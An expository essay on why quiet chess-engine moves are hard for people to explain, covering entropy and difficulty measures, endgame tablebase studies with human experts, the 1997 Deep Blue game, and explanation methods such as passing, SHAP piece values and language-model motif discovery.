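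Suppose an intermediate player, with D = 50, faces a line of eight plies in which every gap is 300 centipawns. Then e^(−300/50) is 0.0025, and the chance of finding each move is 99.75%. Each ply adds about 0.0036 bits, so the whole line has an entropy of 0.03 bits. The player has a 98% chance of finding all eight moves.

If every gap is only 10 centipawns, e^(−10/50) is 0.819 and the chance of finding each move is 55%. Each ply adds 0.863 bits, for a total of 6.9 bits over the line. The chance of finding all eight moves is about 1 in 120.

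Barthelemy treats four bits over eight plies as roughly the limit of what people can manage. Four bits correspond to 16 equally likely outcomes, as when four of the eight plies are nearly forced and each of the others is a choice between two equally likely moves. He supports this limit with general research on human information processing, which found that people are most comfortable with two or three bits. He did not test the limit on chess players.

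Barthelemy then applied the measure to 100 games from the 2023 World Rapid Championship, which contained about 9,500 positions. Stockfish scored about 64% of them within 100 centipawns of equality. With the resolution set for experts, lines above four bits were most common in this range and much rarer when one side was clearly ahead. With the settings for beginners and intermediate players, such lines were common across a wide range of scores. He concludes that engine evaluations often have little practical value for most players, because they depend on moves those players would not find.

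Most quiet advantages fall in the same range, so the games support the idea that these advantages tend to come with lines where the next move is unclear, even to someone who can detect a difference of a tenth of a pawn.

### What the entropy leaves out

All three curves come from the same games between top players, and only the value of D differs. No beginners or intermediate players took part, so the curves show what the formula predicts for weaker players. The resolutions are also rough estimates.

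Whether a line near the four-bit threshold counts as manageable depends heavily on the choice of D. In a line with equal gaps, entropy exceeds four bits when the gap is less than about 0.88 times D, which is 9 centipawns for experts, 44 for intermediate players and 88 for beginners. The line with gaps of 10 has an entropy of 3.6 bits for D = 10 but 5.5 for D = 20, so doubling the estimate of D makes a manageable line unmanageable. Barthelemy reports that the experts' peak near equality persists for values of D up to about 30, which makes the overall pattern more trustworthy than the classification of any single line.

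The engine may also not be accurate enough to measure gaps this small reliably. Later the same year, *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (Barthelemy, 2025) applied the formula to a form of chess with 960 possible starting arrangements. Stockfish's score for the arrangement it rated best for White at depth 30 fell from +81 to about +50 at depth 40. The gap between two moves may be steadier, since their scores may rise and fall together, but 10 centipawns is still a weak basis for calling one of them best.

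The formula also considers only two moves. If five moves are equally good, the chance of picking a particular one at random is 20%, or 2.3 bits, but the formula gives 50%, or one bit. In Gobet's experiment, 15 of the 48 players chose the winning capture, three chose the second-best move, and 30 chose something else. The formula leaves out those 30 and covers only the other 18, of whom 83% found the best move, the share it would predict for a gap of 1.6 times D.

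When several moves are equally good, choosing a different one from the engine does no harm. In the earlier mating example, the rook has five equally good squares, so the gap is zero and the move adds a full bit. High entropy means a player is unlikely to reproduce the engine's exact line, but they may still play well.

The opposite error is more serious for quiet moves. If one quiet move holds a position and every other move loses a piece, the gap is large and the entropy is close to zero, so the formula rates the move as obvious. But the engine may have had to search 20 or 30 plies to measure that gap, and a player who sees no reason to consider the move won't notice the gap.

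Adding the two sides' moves together also hides which side has the choice. Suppose that in an eight-ply line one side has two equally good moves at each turn and the other side's moves are forced. The entropy is four bits whichever side has the choice, but justifying White's play takes one line if White has the choice and 16 if Black does. Barthelemy's paper on the 960 arrangements calculates separate totals for White and Black, which would distinguish the two cases.

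In that paper he also describes the measure more cautiously. He calls it a property of the position, says it is not meant to model human limits, and no longer regards it as an entropy in the strict sense. But he reports that players think longer when the total over ten plies is higher, so the measure is somewhat related to what people find difficult.

### Measuring difficulty by changes of move

Another approach is to look at how an engine's choice of move changes as it searches deeper. In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, Guid and Bratko recount how in 2006 they compared world champions by how far their moves deviated from the program Crafty's. A champion who preferred simple positions would have had an easier test, so Guid and Bratko also needed to estimate how difficult each position was.

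Their measure starts at zero. Each time a deeper search changes the best move, they add the gap in evaluation between the new best move and the second-best one. An obvious recapture is best at every depth and scores zero. A quiet move that becomes best only at depth 12, with a gap of 300 centipawns, adds 300. Both moves would be easy by Barthelemy's formula. If two moves are almost equal and the engine keeps switching between them, each switch adds very little, which also seems right.

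Steenhuisen studied such changes on a larger scale, using Crafty to search 4,500 opening positions to a depth of 18 plies and recording how often new best moves appeared. In *Computer-based estimation of the difficulty of chess tactical problems*, Stoiljkovikj (2015) tried to model human thinking more closely by building search trees of only the moves a person might consider. Features of these trees separated easy tactical problems from difficult ones with high accuracy.

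However, tactical problems have a definite solution, and the method may fail for quiet moves. A modern network can rate a strange quiet move as best from the first ply, because training has built that preference into its evaluation. The engine's choice then never changes, so Guid and Bratko's measure gives zero difficulty to a move that may baffle a grandmaster. The older Crafty had to find by search much of what is built into a current network's evaluation, so the measured difficulty depends on the engine as well as the position.

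Even a perfect measure of this kind would give only indirect evidence about how hard a move is to explain, because finding a move, following its line and understanding the reason for it are different tasks. About two-thirds of Gobet's players missed the winning capture, but a commentator can demonstrate the win in lines of no more than nine plies to anyone who can judge the final positions. A player may also find a routine developing move in seconds and follow the engine's line easily, yet not know why the engine prefers it to another developing move.

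## Cases in which experts tried to explain quiet computer moves

When a commentator fails to explain a quiet engine move, the engine may be wrong about it. Endgame tablebases remove this doubt. A tablebase lists every possible position with a given set of pieces and the result of perfect play from each, so anyone can look up whether a move wins, draws or loses.

Programs build these tables backwards. To find White's wins, a program first marks every position in which Black is in checkmate. It then marks the positions from which White can reach one of these in one move. Next it marks those in which every legal Black move leads to a position already marked as a White win. It repeats the last two steps, going one ply further from mate each time, until it finds nothing new. If neither side can force a win, the position is a draw. A capture or promotion leads into a different table, so programmers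 have to finish the endings that can follow before they start on a larger one, as Lichess' *Op1* explains.

The result is a complete proof that covers every reply, which no engine provides in the middle of a game. Programming errors are still possible, and Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) wrote in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* that the only known way to check for them was to rebuild the table from scratch. Several groups have since built their own tables for the smaller endings, whose values are now about as certain as anything in chess.

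### Two bishops against a knight

For more than a century, endgame books treated king and two bishops against king and knight as a draw in most positions. They relied on a defence that Kling and Horwitz published in 1851, in which the knight stands next to a corner square with its king beside it. In 1983 Ken Thompson of Bell Labs computed the whole ending, about 250 million positions, and found that the bishops win from all but a few of them, in at most 66 moves.

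Thompson did this at the suggestion of John Roycroft, who edited the endgame magazine *EG*. Roycroft then tried to learn the ending from the table, in a project with Donald Michie, an artificial intelligence researcher at the Turing Institute in Glasgow. Roycroft had already mastered another ending, rook against knight, that nobody fully understood before a computer solved it. When Kopec and Niblett tested him on its winning positions in 1980, he played every move perfectly. He chose the two-bishop ending because he expected it to be too hard for an unaided specialist.

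He played against the table twice, first with very little access to it and again after using it as much as he liked. Michie and Hayes-Michie report that he achieved at least partial mastery of the ending but never mastered all of it.

Roycroft also described a 66-move win in five phases:

1. White frees a trapped king or bishop, which may take a dozen moves.
2. White slowly forces Black out of the centre, and Black sets up the Kling and Horwitz defence. This takes about 14 moves.
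3. White manoeuvres for about eight moves to drive the black king out of the defence in a way that stops Black from setting it up again in any corner.
4. For more than 20 moves Black keeps trying to set it up again and keeps failing, until the black king is at the edge of the board near a corner.
5. White wins the knight in about 12 more moves.

Four of these phases, with about 46 of the 66 moves, have an aim that a student could remember, though the student would still have to find the moves. The exception is the fourth phase, where Roycroft could say what Black was trying to do and where the play ended up, but not how White made progress. He wrote of its "excruciating slowness and mystery".

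Roycroft knew that White was winning in all these positions. He could look up any defence in the table and see how White met it, so a doubtful evaluation or a missing line cannot explain what he failed to learn.

### Michie's human window

Roycroft needed a program whose workings people can understand. Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, called the range of such programs the "human window". In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino illustrate the idea with the ending of queen against rook, for which a program could take several forms.

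At one extreme, the program is a table of about four million positions with the best move for each. It needs hardly any computation but a huge amount of memory. At the other extreme, the program contains only the rules of chess and searches the whole game tree before every move, which takes very little memory and an enormous amount of computation. A person can't use either program. Reading the four million entries at one per second would take 46 days without sleep, and reading the 250 million positions with two bishops against a knight would take almost eight years.

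The programs in between use concepts. One kind sorts positions into classes and gives a rule for each class. Another splits the ending into smaller goals, such as driving the king to the edge, and searches only as far as the next goal. Several short searches take far less computation than one long one. Such rules fall in the human window if a player can remember them all and apply them at the board.

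Some endings clearly have such rules. Van Emden and Vellino mention a 98,304-entry table for king and pawn against king, which Clarke described in 1977. Club players handle the same ending with a few ideas about which king gets in front of the pawn and who has to move. The table is correct in every position, but these ideas cover nearly all of them and are a tiny fraction of its size.

Queen against rook is harder, but people can learn it. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) reports that Walter Browne, the United States champion, played this ending against Thompson's machine Belle in 1978, and Belle defended perfectly. A win can take more than 30 moves, and Browne failed to win within the 50 allowed. He then studied the ending and captured the rook on the fiftieth move of his second attempt.

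Alen Shapiro studied the rules themselves. Earlier programs that learned from examples had often produced correct rules that nobody could read. Shapiro split the problem into parts, had an expert supply examples for each part, and obtained rules that people could understand and that classified the endgame positions correctly. The expert and the program together produced a complete explanation, but the expert already knew which parts to split the problem into, and nobody knows this for an ending that nobody understands.

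Michie and Hayes-Michie wanted a program to supply that as well. Their colleague Stephen Muggleton wrote one called CIGOL, which searches for a shorter description of its examples and invents a new term if that helps. They began with an easy task, recognising illegal positions with two kings and a rook. The program received two positions with the kings diagonally next to each other, on ranks 4 and 5 in one and 5 and 6 in the other. It proposed a new relation between the ranks, labelled it "p39" and prompted the user for a name, and the user typed "adjacent".

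The program had found a pattern, and the user recognised it as an idea people already had. If a program looked for patterns in two bishops against a knight, it might well find a useful relation that the user had no name for.

### Thirteen masters and a 71-move win

Michie and Roycroft then turned to queen against two bishops, an ending they considered even less accessible. The books had called this a draw too, and Thompson's table again showed that the stronger side usually wins. Roycroft sent thirteen chess masters and analysts a winning line of the maximum length, 71 moves, and asked them to describe its main features in their own words. The thirteen included the grandmasters John Nunn, Jon Speelman and Jan Timman. Roycroft enclosed his five phases for the other ending as an optional model.

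Only three replied, all on condition of anonymity, and Michie and Hayes-Michie print what they wrote.

The first found the line very hard to understand and saw no phases in it. He or she noted that White avoids a particular drawing position, sometimes wins by zugzwang, and often moves the queen far from the black pieces to control important squares. He or she ended the reply by asking how White wins if Black plays the king to c2 on move 33 or 34. The line Roycroft had sent didn't cover either move.

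The third reply divides the 71-move win into three stages. White frees the king in the first 10 moves, squeezes the black pieces from both sides for the next 33, and pushes them towards a corner in the last 28, like a dog driving sheep into a pen. This is easy to remember, but it would not help a player choose between two queen moves midway through the second stage.

The second reply, by far the longest, names almost everything that happens. White drives the black king to the edge, where threats of mate help the attack. The black bishops form a barrier against the white king, and White breaks it by leaving Black with only moves that weaken its position. The queen keeps attacking from different sides, so Black can't organise a stable defence. The writer had seen all these manoeuvres before, but conceded that he or she might have missed a new one precisely because it was new.

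This expert could not find a rule for the order of the manoeuvres and suspected that there was none. The expert also questioned whether such a line really has phases, saying that we "invent" them when we translate it for people, "but are they really there?" The best players can foresee hardly a tenth of the 71 moves, so they have to think in short manoeuvres whether or not the win really consists of them.

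These replies are evidence on whether experts struggle to explain the moves because they lack a concept or because they have to use words. The second expert had a familiar word for every manoeuvre but still couldn't say why one came before another. If the expert lacked a concept, it was one that would organise the whole win, and no description of the individual moves could make up for it.

Three replies are weak evidence. Ten people did not answer, which Michie and Hayes-Michie attributed to awe at the complexity of the problem, but busy grandmasters could have had other reasons for not replying. The task was also unusually hard. Roycroft had learned his ending by querying the table for a long time, while most of these experts had only one line to study, from a position chosen because the win took as long as possible.

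### The longest wins

Tables with more pieces contain much longer wins. In *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, Stiller (1996) reports a 243-move win in the ending of rook and knight against two knights. That is the number of moves until a capture leads to a smaller ending that White also wins. The longest win with these pieces takes 262 moves when counted to mate.

Stiller's win has no pawns, and neither side captures anything in the first 242 moves. Players often advise following a line until it wins material, which here takes 485 plies.

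With seven pieces on the board, including the kings, ChessBase reports a win that takes 517 moves to reach a decisive capture, found in 2006, and another from 2012 that takes 549 moves to reach mate. By 2022, the longest eight-piece win that Marc Bourzutschky had found in endings without pawns took 584 moves, though some people had speculated that eight-piece wins might take more than 1,000. He prefers not to count to mate, because composers of records can pad the number with captures and promotions. In the 549-move win, White promotes a pawn to a knight after six moves, and the difficulty starts there. Most of these wins would not count in a tournament game, where a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

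Chess writers who have played through such solutions have said that a grandmaster understands them no better than a beginner does. This may be close to the truth for the longest wins, but nobody has tested it. It is clearly an exaggeration for two bishops against a knight, since Roycroft could name the aims of most of a 66-move win.

A table's moves are also harder to explain because it always takes the shortest route, even if another route is one move longer and far easier to describe. Anyone who has learned to mate with king and rook knows a method that wastes moves but always works, which is to keep the enemy king in a box and make the box smaller. A table plays the same ending faster, without using this method. The second of Roycroft's experts pointed out that players don't need the shortest win, only "some organized procedure to which they can work". The failure to explain a perfect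 line therefore doesn't prove that the position has no explicable win, because there may be a slower one that nobody has looked for.

### A bishop move that took thirty years

The tables now cover many endings that arise in ordinary games. Lichess worked with Bourzutschky to put online tables of eight-piece endings in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn block each other's path. These positions make up only 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach.

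One example comes from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov. On move 66, Black could have drawn with a quiet bishop move to h1. Every other move loses. Analysts took about thirty years to settle this convincingly, with the help of a program written for such endings, and the new table confirms it.

The table shows only that the bishop move draws and that the alternatives lose, and how many moves each loss takes. An analyst can use these results to look for the reason, by working out how each of the other bishop moves loses and what those losses have in common. Before the table existed, the analyst would also have had to worry that one of the supposed losses had been misjudged.

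Strong players also manage without any of this. In the sixteenth game of the 1990 match, Kasparov won an eight-piece ending against Karpov and played it quite accurately, judged against the table. But Tigran Petrosian only drew a winning ending against Viktor Korchnoi in 1976. Lichess calls the win he missed tricky even with an engine's help.

### Deep Blue against Kasparov

The best-known quiet computer moves were played with most of the pieces still on the board, in the second game of Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½, which Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, describes as the first time a machine beat a world champion in standard tournament play. At move 36 of the second game, Deep Blue, playing White, could have won pawns by moving its queen to b6. Computers of the time had a reputation for taking whatever they could, but Deep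 Blue exchanged a pair of pawns with 36.axb5 axb5 and then moved its bishop to e4.

The bishop move prevents the counterattack Black gets if White goes straight for the pawns with 36.Qb6 Qe7 37.axb5 Rab8 38.Qxa6. White is then two pawns ahead, but the queen is far from its king. Black gives up a third pawn with 38...e4, which opens a diagonal for the bishop on d6. After 39.Bxe4 Qe5, the black queen attacks the white bishop and threatens a check on h2. If the white bishop is already on e4, the black pawn on e5 can't advance and Black's bishop remains shut in behind it. The pawn exchange on move 36 opens the a-file for White's rooks, so the white queen can still invade later. The queen reached b6 on move 40, and Kasparov resigned five moves later.

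This explanation gives an eight-ply line and a simple reason: White stops Black's counterplay before taking anything. It isn't a proof, because Black is three pawns down at the end of the line and the reader has to trust that the attack is worth something. But any strong player would recognise the idea, and many would have been proud to find it.

Kasparov was baffled that a computer had played this way. He suspected that a person had intervened, and he asked for the program's records, which IBM later published. Such records can show which moves a program searched and how it scored them, which helps to establish that it found a move by itself. He would not have learned anything new from them about the value of the e4 square. The most famous mystery in computer chess was therefore how the machine chose its moves, though they were among the easier computer moves to explain.

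The game also shows how quickly people come to trust a machine's judgement. Within a day, analysts found that Black could apparently have forced a draw by repeated checks from the final position. Kasparov had resigned partly because he assumed that a program capable of 37.Be4 would not have allowed such a simple escape.

### What players say now

Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion, told Lichess at the 2026 Candidates Tournament that people can no longer argue with an engine. They can still disagree with it, he said, "but we have lost the ability to explain why". *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026), a study of written chess advice, quotes the remark.

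Anand was talking about the players' own opinions, although the remark is often read as a statement about the engine's moves. A grandmaster may prefer another move to the engine's choice and have nothing to support the preference. The engine can answer any line the grandmaster offers with a better one. Citing a general principle does not help either, because the engine has good results with moves that break it. This problem differs slightly from failing to see why the engine's move is good, though a player who could explain the engine's move would at least know what the disagreement was about.

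The problem predates chess engines. Anand told Conversations with Tyler that as a young player, when he was beating Kasparov and Karpov, he often found the correct move, "but if you pin me as to why, I didn't really know". More recently he said, in NDTV's *Deep Understanding Of Data True Differentiator In Modern Chess*, that the brain puts together many more patterns than people can explain. Other players may sense the point of an unexplained human move more easily than that of an engine move, because they share much of the same experience.

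In the interview with Lichess, Anand also said that a player who follows the engine's suggestions in an unfamiliar opening, without explanations, is "60% of the way" there. He said such a player can learn the moves in a couple of hours, compared with the six months that the grandmaster Efim Geller once needed, but that the subtleties take longer.

Other players think people give up too early on understanding engine moves. *The Engine Is An Oracle*, an article on how to use engines, argues that "engine move" just means "the best move". Its author analyses about four fast games a day and can't remember the last time the engine's verdict made no sense. When a move is puzzling, playing a few more moves and watching the engine's replies almost always clears it up.

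This is useful evidence about ordinary mistakes in ordinary games. But the article advises readers to focus on big swings in the score and not to worry about moves within half a pawn of each other. A big swing usually means that someone has missed a tactic, while many quiet moves are better than the alternatives by less than half a pawn. Readers who follow this advice will therefore skip many of the moves that are hardest to explain. The author adds that stronger players find it easier to get something useful from an engine, which suggests that a move that puzzles one player may be obvious to a stronger one.

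The grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, in *Mysterious GM Moves*, goes further and argues that no chess move is truly mysterious. His main example is a quiet rook move to e7 that Kasparov played against Karpov in the last game of their 1985 match. Black wanted to push a pawn to f5, but this would have left the king weak and the pawn on h7 undefended. From e7, the rook defended h7 and left the other rook free to go to f8, which made the push possible. The move looks clumsy at first but natural once one knows what Black is preparing. Club players have told Naroditsky that they don't mind playing a strange move once they see its purpose, but they have trouble finding that purpose.

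But his examples are moves by people, who usually have a purpose that a commentator can look for. Kasparov, for example, planned to push the f-pawn. An engine's quiet move may have scored slightly better than another because of small gains in thousands of lines, with no single plan behind it.

### Which moves people remember

Both sides in this disagreement choose their examples after the fact. A move that puzzles the world champion becomes famous, but nobody writes an article about an engine's rook move that a grandmaster understands three moves later. The record wins are an even more extreme selection, since Stiller and Bourzutschky deliberately looked for the longest ones. A collection of such cases would make quiet computer moves look mysterious even if players understood 99 out of 100 within a minute.

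Authors who teach chess have the opposite bias. Naroditsky needed moves he could explain in an article, so he had reason to avoid quiet moves he couldn't explain. A move can also change groups over time. If analysts eventually find the reason for a puzzling move, it becomes a good teaching example, and readers who see it in a book may find it hard to believe that it ever confused anyone.

Roycroft's letter to the thirteen masters avoids some of this, because he chose the line before anyone tried to explain it and Michie's group reported how many did not answer. A fair estimate of how often experts fail to explain quiet engine moves would require the same procedure with a few hundred of them, picked at random from ordinary games. Experts would explain each move, and other players would then use the explanations to choose moves in new positions. The existing cases show only that experts could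 not explain some computer moves even after studying them.

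## Answering why this move was chosen over another

Roycroft asked his thirteen experts to describe the main features of a 71-move win. He could have asked a narrower question, such as why White moved the queen to one square rather than another on move 30. An expert would then need to explain only the difference between two moves, not the whole win.

Philosophers call "Why this move rather than that one?" a contrastive question. In Lipton's example from *Making a Difference*, a drought may explain why a famine in India happened that year and not in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why it happened in India and not in other countries. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of research on how people explain things to each other, follows Lipton in calling the event that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. In chess, the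 fact is the move the engine chose and the foil is some other move.

For Lipton, a good answer names a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. One of his examples is the philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash University in 1979 instead of Oxford. The invitation from Monash explains this only if Oxford did not invite him too. Lewis's own theory required a cause of going to Monash that would not have been a cause of going to Oxford. Lipton objects that the Monash invitation would meet this condition even if Oxford had also invited Lewis, though it would then not explain why he went to Monash instead.

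Likewise, control of an open file doesn't explain why White moved a rook to the d-file instead of the e-file if both files are open. An answer can also explain why a move was better than one alternative but not another. Deep Blue's bishop move to e4 stopped Black's e-pawn from advancing, which explains why it was better than going after the pawns with the queen at once but wouldn't explain why it was better than another move that also stopped the pawn.

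People often don't state the foil, the alternative they have in mind. Miller points out that "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean "instead of leaving it closed" or "instead of opening the window". A player who asks about a rook move may likewise have in mind another square for the rook or a completely different plan. Software that compares the engine's move with the engine's second choice may be using a foil the player never considered. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) argues that the foil should represent the person's own reasoning, so that the answer addresses the gap in it.

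Chess suits contrastive questions unusually well. According to Lipton, the ideal way to find a cause would be to compare a case with itself in a world where things turned out differently. Nobody can do that, so people compare it with a similar case instead. In chess, anyone can take the move back and play the other one, and the two games have the same history up to that point.

An engine can print a line for each of the two moves, but the reader still has to find the difference that matters. Miller argues more generally that giving two complete explanations, one for each outcome, does not take advantage of a contrastive question.

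### When nothing refutes the foil

If the alternative move (the foil) loses the queen for a pawn, showing its refutation is enough to explain why it wasn't chosen. The positions after the two moves may differ in many smaller ways, but the loss of the queen outweighs them all.

Now suppose White can put a knight on d5, which the engine scores at +40, or a rook on the open c-file, which it scores at +25. If White moves the knight, Black's rook reaches the c-file first. If White moves the rook, Black exchanges the knight before it can get to d5. Nothing refutes the rook move, and by the Lichess formula it gives White winning chances about 1.4 percentage points lower than the knight move does.

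There is seldom only one causal difference between fact and foil, and Lipton acknowledges that he has not worked out what an explanation requires when several differences work against each other. A commentator can say that the knight on d5 is worth slightly more than the open file, but this only repeats the engine's scores in words.

Some programs now build the comparison into their explanations. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) trained a model called QUEEN that analyses the positions after its top candidate moves. It combines these analyses into a text explaining why one move is best and where the others fall short, and is then trained on such texts. But the researchers use tactical puzzles to test how well the model can back up its recommendations. The wrong moves in such puzzles usually have a clear refutation, so good results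 there are weak evidence of how well it explains the choice over a move that is only slightly worse.

### Letting one side pass

Players can look for the point of a quiet move by letting one side move twice in a row. The rules forbid passing, but analysis software allows it. To see what a move threatens, they play it and let the opponent pass. To see what it prevents, they pass instead of playing it and look at the opponent's best move. For example, if White passes instead of playing h2–h3 and a black rook gives mate on the first rank, the purpose of the pawn move is to give the king an escape square.

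*Practicing the Method of Comparison with engines*, by the Lichess user Xmask, applies this to a strange engine recommendation for Black, a pawn move to h5. If Black passes instead, White's bishop can go to e3 for a score of +130 or to f4 for +40. After the pawn move, the same bishop moves score −80 and −70. The pawn move therefore spoils both, but the scores don't show how.

Xmask then played the same moves in both versions of the position, one with the pawn on h5 and one in which Black had passed. After the bishop move to f4, the reason for the pawn move did not appear until 14 plies after the pawn had moved. The pawn move let Black's rook go to h6, so Black could answer a rook check on d1 by putting a bishop on d6. Without the pawn move, White was winning at that point.

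This does explain a puzzling move, although it covers only some of White's replies, as Xmask acknowledges. It also compares the pawn move with passing, which shows why the move is better than doing nothing. Many useful moves would look good in that comparison, and a student may want to know why this one is better than a sensible alternative.

Passing is misleading in zugzwang, where the player's only problem is having to move. It would make the rook move to h2 in the earlier mating example look pointless. Engines have the same difficulty when they decide which branches to skip by letting one side pass. *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (2008) notes that zugzwang is rare in middlegames but not in endgames, especially those with only kings and pawns, so programs avoid the technique there.

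A single pass may also be too short to reveal a plan. In Nigel Short's famous 1991 game against Jan Timman, Short's king walked from h2 through g3 and f4 to g5 to help give mate. In *Finding Threats and Piece Manoeuvres with Engines*, the Lichess user jk_182 looked for such plans by searching Stockfish's best line for a piece that moves several times in a row. This method works for a common knight manoeuvre in the Ruy Lopez, but not for Short's king walk. Because Stockfish's search found the coming mate, its line had Black give up the queen after the king's second move, so the rest of the walk never appeared.

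A participant in the discussion of *Finding Threats and Piece Manoeuvres with Engines* suggested having Black play moves that do nothing, such as moving a bishop from a8 to b7, and watching what the engine plays for White. *The Null Move*, from ChessBase, similarly uses the pass command in the company's software to show where one side's pieces usually go in an opening. Repeated passes can reveal an aim, but with enough free moves almost any plan succeeds, including plans that Black could stop with one ordinary move.

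### Taking a piece off the board

Players also judge the importance of a piece by imagining the board without it. Spinnato (2025) does this with an engine in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*. He converts Stockfish's score into White's winning chance, using the same curve as Lichess, and records how that chance changes as he removes pieces.

In one example, White has a king on f3 and rooks on e3 and e4, and Black has a king on c7 and a queen on c6. With White to move, White's winning chance is 50%. Without the rook on e3, it falls to 27.7%, a loss of 22.3 percentage points. But a piece's value depends on what else is on the board, so Spinnato uses SHAP, a method that averages the piece's effect over all combinations of the other pieces.

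We can picture the calculation as starting with only the two kings and adding the other pieces one at a time. Three pieces can be added in six orders. The table shows how adding the rook on e3 changes White's winning chance.

| Pieces already on the board, besides the kings | Number of orders | Winning chance before and after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 50% to 98% | +48 |
| The other rook | 1 | 98.3% to 99.7% | +1.4 |
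| The queen | 1 | 1.7% to 28.3% | +26.6 |
| The other rook and the queen | 2 | 27.7% to 50% | +22.3 |

The average over the six orders is 28.1 points. The other rook's value is also about 28 points and the queen's is −56, so the three values add up to zero and White's chance stays at 50%.

The method can reveal facts that players would recognise. In one ending, an active white rook is worth 56 points and a trapped black rook only 32. In another position, a white pawn has a negative value for White because it gets in the way of checkmate in some variations.

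Spinnato warns that these averages do not measure the effect of removing a piece from the actual position, as the difference between 28.1 and 22.3 shows. The method also cannot assign a value to a king, since a position without one is illegal. In one of his examples, the best move is a quiet king move to g1, and the analysis misses the piece that matters. The number of combinations doubles with each extra piece. He puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces besides the kings, which takes around five minutes, and many middlegames have more.

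A bigger problem is that the method explains a position's score rather than the choice between two moves. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* distinguishes counterfactual explanations, which change the input, from contrastive ones, which compare two outcomes. One could calculate the values after each of two quiet moves and look for pieces whose values differ. But removing a knight also removes about three pawns' worth of material, which could easily hide the small benefit of having it on d5 instead of c3. Spinnato has not tested whether his values help anyone learn.

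### Comparing the positions that follow

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) compares two moves by the positions they lead to. It explains the choice with motifs, which are features a position either has or lacks, such as a passed pawn or an exposed king. A good motif should appear in the positions that follow the better move but not in those that follow the alternative.

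They test this on 100 positions from master games. They leave out forced mates, because the mating line is already the explanation, and positions with an overwhelming advantage, where the explanation is often trivial.

All scores are from the point of view of the player to move. The best move must score between +75 and +125 centipawns, and no other move may reach +75. The foil must score between −125 and +50, at least 75 below the best move and within 50 of the second-best. The Lichess formula gives a best move at +100 a winning chance of about 59%, and a foil at +25 about 52%. Such a foil is noticeably worse, but usually not because it loses a piece.

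The benefit of the better move may take a while to appear, so Stockfish plays on after each move. It continues for at least six plies until it reaches a quiet position, then branches into several plausible continuations. In the end, each starting position has three groups of later positions, all of them quiet:

- 12 positives, which follow the best move and keep its advantage.
- 12 negatives, which follow the foil and don't have that advantage.
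- 8 nearby negatives, which follow the best move but lose the advantage through a later mistake.

These positions come 8 to 26 plies after the starting position. A nearby negative shares all but the last two plies with a continuation that keeps the advantage. In those two plies, the player makes a weaker move and Stockfish replies with its best move, and neither side captures or promotes. This resembles a controlled experiment, in which two cases differ only in the factor under study.

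A language model is given four positive and four negative examples and proposes motifs as short programs that return true or false for any position. Press and Golubev then run each motif on 24 positions that were not among the examples, eight from each of three groups. The motif's score is its lowest accuracy on any one group.

In one example, the motif is "Black has a pawn on d6", which separates the positives from the negatives but does little to explain why White is better. The pawn is still on d6 after White has lost the advantage, so it can't be what the advantage consists of. Suppose a motif like this is right on all eight positives and all eight negatives, but wrong on all eight nearby negatives. Its accuracies are 100%, 100% and 0%, so its score is 0, even though it is right on 16 of the 24 positions. A motif that is right on seven of the eight positions in each group scores 0.875.

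### How BinProp finds motifs

When Press and Golubev asked language models for motifs directly, most answers described details of the board. One motif from Anthropic's Fable 5 checked whether White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5. One from Anthropic's Opus 5 required only that each side have a queen and at least one rook. Both motifs fitted the examples but scored 0.

Their own method, BinProp, first has a model build a collection of general motifs. It uses 100,000 winning positions, with scores from +125 to +250, and 100,000 losing positions, with scores from −250 to −125. The procedure has 100 steps:

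1. The model proposes a motif as a program.
2. BinProp runs it on the positions and subtracts its frequency in the losing ones from its frequency in the winning ones. "The player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, a difference of 56 points.
3. It rejects the motif if the difference is one point or less.
4. It checks for overlap. If more than 70% of the winning positions with the new motif also have an existing one, it keeps the new motif only if its difference is larger, and drops the old one.
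5. The model receives feedback, including examples of positions where a rejected motif failed, and tries again.

To explain a particular move, BinProp calculates how often each motif is true on the four positives and how often it is false on the four negatives. The lower of the two percentages is the motif's fit. BinProp multiplies the fit by the difference from step 2, ranks the motifs by the result and selects up to three.

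This ranking favours broad motifs. Opus 5 found the motifs "positional dominance without material deficit", with a difference of 34.8 points, and "dangerous advanced passed pawn", with a difference of 5. Even if the passed-pawn motif fit all eight examples perfectly and the broad one had a fit of only 50%, the broad motif would rank higher, with 17.4 against 5. A player would probably learn more from hearing about the pawn.

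The scores depend little on the ranking formula. In tests with four models, choosing at random among the motifs with a fit of at least 50% worked about as well. Ignoring the fit was much worse and cut Qwen3.5's score from 0.178 to 0.016. It is also unclear whether the feedback helps. In shorter runs with the same amount of compute, some models did better with feedback and others when they proposed each motif independently.

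### Results

| Model | Direct prompting | BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.102 | 0.174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.062 | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.173 | 0.214 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.079 | 0.216 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.051 | 0.233 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.085 | 0.254 |
| Opus 5 | 0.049 | 0.291 |
| Fable 5 | 0.031 | 0.296 |
| Average | 0.079 | 0.235 |

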